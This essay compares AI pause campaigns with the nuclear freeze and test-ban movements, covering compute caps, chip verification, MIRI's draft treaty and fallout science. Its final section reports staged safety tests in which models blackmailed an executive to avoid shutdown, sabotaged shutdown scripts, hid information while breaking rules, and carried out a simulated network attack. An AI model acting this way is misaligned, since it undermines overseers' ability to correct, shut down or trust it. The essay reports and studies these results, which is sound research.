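Other campaigns have kept their demand to one sentence by asking for less. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* pledge calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Online video creators with a combined 300 million subscribers promote it, and the Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to legislators. A "slowdown" is easy to agree with, but a government could claim to have met the demand by doing almost anything.

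### Freeze AI Now

On its walkout page, Irreplaceable recalls that experts called a nuclear freeze naive. It also claims that after the 1982 rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", which overstates the evidence. The page quotes industry insiders such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The freeze campaign similarly used the support of former officials, including former CIA director William Colby and the diplomat George Kennan.

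Eighteen organisations joined the walkout as partners, including the consumer group Public Citizen, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and the women's rights group UltraViolet. Most are progressive, and none is recognisably religious or conservative. This is the clearest difference from 1982, when the churches took the demand to towns that had voted for Reagan.

About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on the day, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), which counted 50 participating cities and campuses. If two dozen was typical, the national total was closer to 1,200 than to the few thousand that turnout at Purchase implied. Either total would have been a modest first showing for a coalition that included a nurses' union.

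On 30 November 2026, Semafor reported that an anti-AI group was launching a new campaign. The next day, Rothman cited the report as evidence that campaigners "seeking to freeze AI development" had chosen the nuclear freeze as their model. The group is probably Irreplaceable, since no other AI campaign had adopted that model so openly.

### What a freeze would have to freeze

A warhead is an object that someone has to build, but an AI model's capability is harder to determine, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, sometimes long after. A ban on building anything more capable than today's best system therefore has to limit something that can be measured before training.

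The most natural substitute is the amount of computing used to train a model. Regulators can set a cap and forbid training runs above it. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow performance that once took eight times as much computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would reopen the argument.

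Developers build a model in stages, and a halt to one stage can leave others running. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Smaller-scale research inside the company continued and would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Yet the Common Dreams article on Sanders described Anthropic as halting development of its most advanced models. If reporters can disagree about whether one company has paused, a treaty would need to define much more precisely what has to stop.

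A halt to new releases would be easy to observe, and Trazzi demanded one from Google DeepMind. But it would let a company keep training models and using them privately. Sonntagsblatt reports that shortly before a PauseAI rally in Munich on 28 November, an Anthropic mathematician published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, after working with a Claude model that the company had not released. People mainly worried about losing control of AI may consider a powerful model inside a laboratory more dangerous than one on sale.

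**Internal use.** Some campaigners have therefore chosen a narrower target, recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build better AI. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in November 2026, wanted the company to stop the practice and lobby for a treaty between two countries. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. This rule would fit an AI freeze better than a general ban on development would, because it names a particular act, but it would be hard to police from outside. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* stresses how little of AI training anyone can physically see.

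Data centres are the easiest targets to count, and local campaigners have had the most success with them. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) reports that voters and officials approved 40 data-centre moratoriums across the United States on election day 2026. A moratorium can limit a company's future computing capacity, but it doesn't affect data centres already running.

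The timing of a freeze also matters to those who are behind. Reagan's supporters feared that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead. An AI freeze would preserve the lead of whichever companies and countries were ahead when it began, so everyone else would have a reason to ask for a later date. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nuclear planners could argue that small differences hardly mattered when each side could already destroy the other, but a few months' lead in AI may be worth a great deal of money.

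### Good policy, bad politics

Some people who would welcome a pause doubt that campaigners should ask for one. They think a general warning, such as "this technology could hurt our kids", would appeal to more people than a demand to stop a product many of them use. Supporters of an explicit demand reply that opponents of genetically modified crops and nuclear power attacked the technology directly and won restrictions in some countries. PauseAI adds that politicians need evidence of public support before they act. At a conference PauseAI held at the European Parliament, a member of the parliament told the group she agreed with it but could do nothing without that support.

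The nuclear record partly supports both sides. Forsberg's success is evidence for choosing a demand that most people already accept, since she deliberately gave up the unilateral disarmament that many activists wanted. It is weaker evidence for a vague demand, because she still named the activities that would stop. She made her proposal acceptable by making it mutual and letting each country keep the weapons it had. Campaigners who replace "pause" with "slowdown" or "safety" are making a different compromise. They gain supporters without committing them to a policy, so a politician can agree with them without having to do anything.

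A harder problem for a pause is that AI, unlike warheads, already has customers. The strict version of an AI pause would partly avoid this problem, because it would stop new and more powerful models but leave existing ones available. The phrase "Freeze AI" does not make this clear, so someone who relies on a chatbot at work could reasonably think that the campaign wants to take it away.

### Extinction and present harms

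The limited reach of a pause also helps explain a tension within the movement. People who fear extinction want to stop the next generation of models. Others are angry about what AI is already doing to jobs, artists, children or water supplies. Halting new training would not bring back a lost job or remove a harmful chatbot from a teenager's phone.

The London march of 28 February 2026 brought the two groups together. Phil Hazelden, a programmer worried about extinction, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb". He disliked what he called a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood and felt that the other side was not cooperating. Some critics of the industry are suspicious in turn, and dismiss talk of extinction as hype that helps the companies sell their products. The two camps also disagree about facts. Opponents of data centres object most often to their water use, but some AI safety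 advocates think this complaint is greatly exaggerated.

The two camps have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina Democratic primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, while a political action committee led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Foushee, who narrowly won. Sanders wants to unite the camps and may be the politician best placed to do it, but neither can count on the other's votes.

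The freeze campaign had its own quarrels between moderates and abolitionists, but both feared the same weapons. A halt was less than the abolitionists wanted, but it moved in their direction. But a ban on superintelligence may do nothing for a taxi driver whose job is at risk from existing software.

One response is to write a longer list of demands. Unions, Christian leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a coalition about as mixed as the freeze campaign's. Dawn reports that the declaration's measures include labels for AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) combines a temporary pause with demands for data protection,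 transparency and public benefit. Such lists can attract varied signatories because each finds something to like, but legislators can also adopt the easiest items and leave out the pause.

Irreplaceable has tried to keep one demand and link every grievance to it. In its appeal, supporters say they "will not give up our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". At the San Francisco rally, an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke to a crowd carrying signs about water and data centres. That is more cooperation than Hazelden saw in London, but the crowd was only two dozen people, and a coalition that small is easy to hold together.

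A short demand that asks all sides to stop together can recruit people to a campaign on AI, as it did for the nuclear freeze, and the growth of Stop the AI Race is early evidence of this. But the nuclear demand also made clear to officials which activities to stop, and it was a step towards what nearly every faction wanted. AI campaigners have not yet written a demand that does both. They could come closer by naming an act, such as starting a larger pretraining run or using a new model to train its successor, and pairing it with one protection that people would notice in their own lives. Until they do, governments and companies can decide for themselves what counts as a pause.

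## Getting rival states to stop together: reciprocity and verification

Forsberg's Call avoided the charge of unilateral disarmament because it made the same demand of the Soviet Union and the United States. For a mutual halt to become policy, the Soviet government also had to be willing to stop, and each side needed a way to detect whether the other had started again.

### What the superpowers could check

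The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with the arms agreements of the 1970s mainly through satellite photographs. The agreements forbade both countries to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them, and missile silos, submarine yards and bomber bases were too big to disguise for long. A photograph could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 used a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten.

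Seismographs thousands of kilometres away could identify a large underground nuclear test with confidence, because explosions and earthquakes leave different traces. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. Tests below a few kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) were harder to tell from small earthquakes, and a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavern.

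Factories and storage sites were the hardest places to verify. A warhead fits in a lorry, and satellites could not count the warheads in a bunker or see what was being assembled inside a plant. Freeze supporters replied that a complete halt is easier to check than a limit. Under a limit of 1,000 missiles, the 1,001st looks like all the others, but under a halt a single new missile proves a violation. A few hidden warheads would also have mattered little when each side already had thousands. The INF Treaty of 1987 later let each country post inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

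### Gorbachev's moratorium and the seismic monitors

On 6 August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, that Moscow had completed a series of tests just before stopping, and that nobody could verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

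During the moratorium, a private American group took on the verification problem. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation better known for lawsuits over pollution, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American seismologists would set up instruments around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would get equivalent stations near the Nevada site. By July the Americans were recording in Kazakhstan.

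The more important result was political. American officials had long argued that Moscow would never accept foreign monitors near its secret military sites, and now Moscow had accepted them. The scientists also found that the ground there was quiet and its hard rock carried signals well, so nearby stations could pick up much smaller explosions than distant ones. But the stations recorded no Soviet tests during the moratorium, because there were none, and when testing resumed, the Soviet side had the instruments switched off during its own tests. Seismographs also could not detect weapons production or storage.

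Congress put the project to use within weeks. In August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton for a year, provided that the Soviet Union kept to the same limit and accepted monitors on its territory. Supporters could point to monitors already there. House Democrats dropped the measure in October, just before the Reykjavik summit, in return for Reagan's promise to seek ratification of two older testing treaties. Congress did not impose a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Gorbachev's unilateral test moratorium did not persuade the Reagan administration, but it gave the administration's domestic opponents an argument they had lacked.

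### What an AI inspector could see

Large data centres are the closest AI equivalent to missile silos. Their size is usually given in *H100-equivalents*, after a widely used Nvidia chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide policing an AI agreement into three tasks: making sure known chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

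New chips are fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

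A hidden cluster can be detected mainly by its electricity use and cooling equipment, and smaller clusters need less of both. The table combines descriptions of clusters with estimates of how long each would need to exceed a cap on the number of calculations used in training. It assumes that each chip sustains 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about half its rated speed.

| Hidden cluster | Power | Seen from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
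|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | Cooling plant far too large for the building | About 28 hours | About 3 years |
| 1,000 chips | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | About 12 days | Over 30 years |
| 100 chips | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months | Over 300 years |

The two caps are the lowest and highest among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Satellites could do much of the verification for the higher cap, since even the smallest cluster they reliably detect would need years to exceed it. The lower cap could be broken with a cluster in a container that no satellite could pick out. A government might also be able to hide a larger site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on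 some aircraft carriers could supply, so a secret site would not have to draw on the public grid.

Algorithmic progress has recently cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that pace, the higher cap would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to stay adequate. A long pause would therefore eventually need a cap in the range where hidden clusters are hardest to find, unless it also stopped the research that reduces the computing needed for training.

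Restrictions on research look much harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is close to undetectable. Inspection is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat eventually needs more chips, and because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Scher lists 28 ways to check on them, from rewards for whistleblowers to automated review of company code, but is unsure whether these would be enough together. Verification would also get harder as AI systems take over research, because a secret project could then run on chips and a copy of a capable model, with fewer people who might reveal it.

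A cap on training would also miss a company's private use of a model it has already trained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests detecting undeclared work of this kind inside known data centres with security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, and power sensors. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence would back these up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think six such layers could each give meaningful assurance, but only the measures that rely on people are close to ready. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined cheat.

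### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed attempt to turn all this into a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The draft appeared in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), and a conference version (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett) followed in July 2026.

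The draft is at the strict end of the range. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the scale of many models already in use, and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². To deal with hidden clusters, it requires owners to move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that inspectors can enter. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ calculations. The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Existing models would stay available.

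Many of the proposed mechanisms come from arms control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) traces the plan to gather chips into declared sites to the START I treaty on long-range weapons, and the plan to monitor chip factories partly to the INF Treaty. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, and if sanctions and other measures failed, members could attack a facility that was building superintelligence.

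One weakness is the governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and act by unanimous agreement. Since the council approves short-notice inspections, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by protecting each side's right to use its own spies and satellites, much as the treaties of the 1970s did. Its researchers acknowledge that the agreement would cost the United States its lead, that its monitoring could help an authoritarian government, and that the political will for it does not exist.

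A gentler scheme lets development continue at first and pauses it later. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). They sign in 2029, pause in 2035 when systems match the best human experts, and restart in 2040. This requires less of governments now, but by the time of the pause AI could do most AI research, which on Scher's analysis makes secret work hardest to detect.

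### How long a halt could hold

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its baseline, the follower gets about four-fifths of its early progress from the leader's ideas spreading, so when the leader stops, the follower also slows down and takes 12 months to close the gap.

Because both countries keep buying chips during a pause, a follower that broke the agreement after two years would need less than six months to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive to be worth it after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These numbers are illustrative and depend on assumed payoffs, but the case that a pause gets harder to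 sustain over time is convincing, and that is a problem for a plan with a five-year pause.

An AI halt that covers training but lets chip factories run at full speed leaves a gap that Forsberg avoided by including production in her freeze. A cap on chip production would slow Gan's clock, and the MIRI draft goes part of the way toward one by putting factories under monitoring or shutting them down. But a cap would also hurt the industry that earns the most from AI, so it would be much harder for a campaign to win than a rule about training.

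### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Governments are not close to discussing any of these drafts. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The American text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for the field, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump ruled out slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that China wanted "to stop our progress because we're leading" and that he did not want to open up American technology.

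In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release.

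Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reported that the Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI but that neither leader announced a breakthrough. A new American rule tightening China's access to advanced chips took effect the same day.

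MIRI's staged route to a treaty starts with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and with each country tracking its chips. Communication channels come only after that. The September agreement set up a channel without those first steps. The two sides in the Cold War had been negotiating about nuclear tests for five years before they set up their hotline in June 1963, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty that followed weeks later offers limited encouragement.

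### The race objection and the Soviet parallel

The most common argument against a pause is that whoever stops first loses the lead. For a single company this is close to true, since its American rivals are only months behind and nothing obliges them to stop. A country would also lose its lead, but more slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American halt, and Gan's model gives a year. A short pause announced as an offer, as Gorbachev's was, might therefore be tolerable. But Gorbachev could postpone a nuclear test and lose little, whereas months of delay in AI would mean losing revenue, customers and perhaps military advantage.

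The objection has much less force against a mutual halt, which is why campaigners keep asking for one. The remaining question is whether the rival would agree and keep its word. When Soviet leaders publicly endorsed a freeze in the 1980s, American opponents took this as proof that it favoured Moscow. Trump's remark about China follows the same logic, under which a rival's willingness to stop hurts the case almost as much as its refusal. The only good answer to that suspicion is verification that doesn't depend on trust, and the seismic stations were persuasive because they were instruments in the ground.

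China has no independent movement for an AI pause, and Western campaigners can press only one of the two governments. The Soviet Union was much the same. Its official peace committee repeated government policy, and the police harassed the small independent group that did not. Gorbachev still stopped nuclear testing, so the lack of a Chinese movement doesn't rule out China signing an agreement. But the decision would rest with a few people whom outside campaigns can't easily reach.

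The more worrying difference is that Xi has called for human control but has not offered to halt anything, whereas Gorbachev made the first concession. Gorbachev also led a country that was being exhausted by its military spending. Beijing hopes to catch up in a technology it counts on for growth, and American chip controls give it reason to suspect that any American proposal is meant to keep it behind.

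Reciprocity carries over to AI in part. The demand for a mutual halt transfers well, and inspectors could probably verify a halt to the largest training runs while chip-making stays concentrated in a few firms. They could not yet verify a halt to research or to private use of existing models, and no rival has shown that it is willing to stop. Campaigners cannot make rivals willing, but they could help with verification, as an environmental group did in 1986. If a Western developer and a Chinese one each let outside engineers install monitors in a single data centre, legislators would have a better example to cite than a hotline.

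## Making an undemonstrated danger concrete: fallout science and AI demonstrations

The seismic stations in Kazakhstan gave American legislators something physical to point to. Campaigners against weapons tests had also needed physical evidence in the 1950s, because nobody could see, smell or taste fallout. Scientists in St. Louis provided it by measuring fallout in children's teeth. AI campaigners have a harder task because the catastrophe they warn of has not happened on any scale.

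### From Bikini Atoll to the milk supply

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had misunderstood one of the reactions in the fuel, and the bomb released almost three times the force they expected, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014). Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the whole crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one crew member died. By early April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing.

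Americans could still think of fallout as a danger to people in the Pacific until scientists tracked strontium-90, a product of the explosions that did not exist before nuclear weapons. Strontium behaves like calcium, so it passes from rain to grass to cows' milk and into children's bones, where it gives off radiation for decades. The US Public Health Service tested milk from five cities and reported in 1958 that St. Louis had the highest strontium-90 level. It added that someone who drank such milk for life would take in only about a quarter of the safe amount.

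### The Baby Tooth Survey

That spring, scientists and other residents of St. Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information to explain such findings to the public. It had 185 founding members, including 93 women and 36 doctors, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Many opposed testing, but the committee never took an official position on it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*.

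In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal Nature that scientists collect baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 people had absorbed. Autopsies provided only a few scattered samples of bone. The front baby teeth form around the time of birth and change little afterwards, so a tooth that a seven-year-old lost in 1958 recorded the fallout of 1951. Families were throwing away teeth that could provide a baseline from before the first hydrogen bomb tests in 1952.

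The committee began collecting baby teeth in December 1958 under the physician Louise Reiss. Women volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores and catalogued the teeth that came back. Children who donated a tooth received a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". In spring 1960 the volunteers gathered 10,000 teeth in a single month, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's public booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*. By 1970 they had about 300,000.

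A federal grant of $197,454 paid for a laboratory at Washington University's dental school, where technicians crushed the teeth in batches and measured their radiation. Because the grant came from the Public Health Service, which had reassured people about the milk, officials found it harder to dismiss the work as propaganda.

Reiss published the first results in November 1961, which showed that children born in 1954 had far more strontium-90 in their teeth than children born in 1951. Accounts of the survey measure the total rise from different years, putting it at thirtyfold since 1951, fiftyfold since 1950 or a hundredfold since 1945. Levels also rose and fell with the number of tests, which left little doubt that the tests were the cause.

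The survey measured the children's exposure, though, and did not follow up on their health, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. A mother could learn that children her son's age had absorbed much more strontium-90 than their older siblings, but not whether he was more likely to get cancer.

### The dispute over small doses

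Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, made claims about illness from fallout. After he spoke at Washington University in May 1957, he and two professors there, Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. More than 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks, and in January 1958 Pauling presented 9,235 signatures from around the world to the United Nations. The National Library of Medicine quotes President Eisenhower lamenting the interference of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence". Time magazine objected that the appeal did not mention inspection.

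Scientists disagreed about what a very small dose of radiation does. The Public Health Service assumed a threshold, a dose below which radiation does no harm. Pauling and the geneticist Hermann Muller thought harm rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Suppose they were right and fallout gave each person an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Few people would change their habits over such a risk, but it would mean about 29,000 deaths among the 2.9 billion people then alive. If there were a threshold, the same fallout might cause no cancer deaths.

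Pauling debated the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, on San Francisco television in February 1958. Pauling said that testing at the current rate would cause disease through genetic mutations in 15,000 children a year. Teller replied that nobody had proved any damage with decent statistics. He compared the danger to being an ounce overweight (Paradowski, 2023, *Scientists Campaign Against Nuclear Testing*). He also spoke with feeling about Soviet rule in his native Hungary, and according to *The Pauling-Teller Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology, he held the advantage throughout.

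Radiation regulators now generally assume that no dose is completely safe, although scientists still argue about the lowest doses. In 1958 a viewer had no way to choose between two eminent men with different estimates. The tooth survey gave both sides a number from local children to argue from, but it didn't settle the dispute.

### What the teeth changed

Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the findings at congressional hearings in 1963. Her son remembered President Kennedy telephoning her at home to discuss them. Washington University credits the early results with helping persuade Kennedy to negotiate a test ban, but the talks had begun in 1958, three years before Reiss published anything. Paradowski attributes their success mainly to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into compromise.

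Fallout's influence is easier to see in what the treaty covered. The treaty stopped only the tests that spread fallout around the world. When Kennedy presented it on television in July 1963, he conceded that the number of children with cancer might seem statistically small, but said this was not a statistical issue. To win over the Senate, he promised the military an ambitious programme of underground tests. The two superpowers had carried out nearly 500 tests by 1963, and they carried out more than 700 underground in the following 18 years.

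Paradowski explains that most citizens were angry about fallout rather than testing, so few objected once the explosions moved underground. Scientists had made one harm visible, and governments removed that harm without slowing the arms race. Campaigners who want to stop a whole technology should expect the same response if they win public support by pointing to a single side effect.

### Imagining a war nobody had seen

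Campaigners in the 1980s feared nuclear war, which, unlike fallout, could not be measured in people's teeth. Doctors from Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group founded in 1961, made the danger concrete with maps of the audience's own city, on which people could look for their own streets. The doctors drew circles around an imagined downtown explosion and described who would die in each ring and how few hospitals would remain.

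Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) considers whether a full-scale nuclear war would end the human species. Schell admitted that nobody knew, and scientists couldn't find out by experiment because there is only one Earth. He argued that since extinction would be a loss beyond comparison, people had no right to risk it and should act as if nuclear war would cause it. Many AI campaigners reason the same way. The usual objection is that the argument works for any imaginable disaster, however unlikely, so it needs some independent reason to think the danger is real. Schell could point to the known effects of radiation and the thousands of warheads already built.

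In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war would block out the sun and cause a "nuclear winter", with temperatures falling to −25°C in their main scenario. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes how Sagan hired a public relations firm and announced the result in Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine with some 80 million readers, before the scientific paper appeared. In 1986 two other climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, estimated a much milder cooling. Because Sagan had publicized the more severe estimate first, his critics could then easily call the whole warning exaggerated.

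Powell also notes that the Parade article suggested only a small remedy. A box headed "Something you can do" invited readers to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

### Did *The Day After* change minds?

Three weeks later, on 20 November 1983, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million people watched. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that the film's makers called it apolitical and turned down help from the Pentagon, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. Freeze campaigners obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. They and their opponents both expected the film to change public opinion.

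Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, tested this with random national telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, before and after the film aired. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, the network, counselling services and antinuclear groups. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed, and no new wave of activism followed. Unexpectedly, the film helped Reagan, as some viewers rallied behind him.

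Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, got different results by surveying the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were more troubled by nuclear war and more of them intended to do something about it, especially those who had watched. But they also felt less able to make a difference, and fewer wanted to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film, so the publicity around it probably mattered as well.

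The two findings are compatible. A large majority of Americans already supported a freeze, so there were few people left to convert, and a survey taken within hours could not detect slower changes. The film did attract attention, and nuclear war briefly topped Gallup's list of the country's problems the following month. Schofield and Pavelchak had no comparison group unexposed to the publicity, so they could not rule out other causes, such as tension over new missiles in Europe. Overpeck similarly concludes that the film had little effect on opinion about a freeze but drew many people into the debate.

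The loss of confidence should worry campaigners most. A frightening film can provoke either worry or despair. Powell cites a study by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984, in which students who worried about nuclear war tended to take an interest in politics, while those who despaired about it tended to avoid politics.

Reagan saw the film before the broadcast. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan's diary only partly supports this. In the passage quoted by The Nation, he wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed" and determined "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, and he went ahead with the missiles in Europe. The film may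 have deepened a conviction he already held.

### A catastrophe without a Hiroshima

Freeze campaigners were also warning of an event that nobody had seen, a war between nuclear superpowers, but they had a great deal of evidence to extrapolate from. Doctors had treated survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and physicists could calculate the effects of a larger bomb. People could reasonably disagree about nuclear winter, but not about whether a warhead would destroy Kansas City.

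AI campaigners must first establish that a capable system might pursue aims its developers did not intend and that people might be unable to stop it. Critics dispute these claims as well as the scale of the harm that might follow. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) found that the risks felt too abstract to most people and that AI had not had a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Incidents in 2026, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, have made these claims easier to believe, but none of them killed anyone.

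The fallout campaign is a more encouraging precedent than the freeze in this respect. Its supporters won with a measurement of exposure and a plausible theory of harm, without identifying the particular children whom fallout had made ill.

### Staged tests of AI models

Researchers have tried to make the danger concrete by putting AI models in invented situations where they could misbehave without hurting anyone. The best-known examples come from the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and two small research groups, Palisade Research and Apollo Research.

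| Test | What researchers set up | What the model did | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair | Threatened to reveal the affair | Claude Opus 4, 96% of runs; OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 80% |
| Palisade Research, 2025 | A model solving maths problems received a warning that its computer would soon shut down, and an instruction to allow it | Sabotaged the shutdown | OpenAI's o3, 7 of 100 runs; 79 of 100 without the instruction |
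| OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025 | A model did tasks in which it could gain by secretly breaking a rule | Hid or distorted relevant information | o3, 13% of the time; 0.4% after special training |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | A model attacked a simulated company network in an exercise of 32 steps | Completed every step | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |

In the British test, unlike the other three, the researchers asked for the attack. That test measured what a model could do, while the others tested for things a model would do unprompted or against instructions. Campaigners need evidence of both, because a system that never disobeys is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands, and a disobedient one can do little harm if its abilities are limited.

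Critics object that the researchers arranged the results. Anthropic's team deliberately closed off the model's other ways of avoiding replacement, and the affair was a convenient detail. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the shutdown test and found that the sabotage stopped when they told the model plainly that shutting down took priority over finishing its maths. In their view, conflicting instructions had confused the model, and it was not trying to survive. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compared this line of research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when enthusiastic scientists relied on striking anecdotes and used too few controls.

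Defenders of staged demonstrations reply that car makers stage crash tests too. A contrived test can show that a behaviour is possible, and a good one compares conditions. Anthropic found that direct instructions not to harm people or exploit personal information reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Claude blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55 per cent) than when it wrote that it was probably in a test (6.5 per cent). What a model writes about its situation is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour, but this result counts against the idea that Claude was only playing along with a test.

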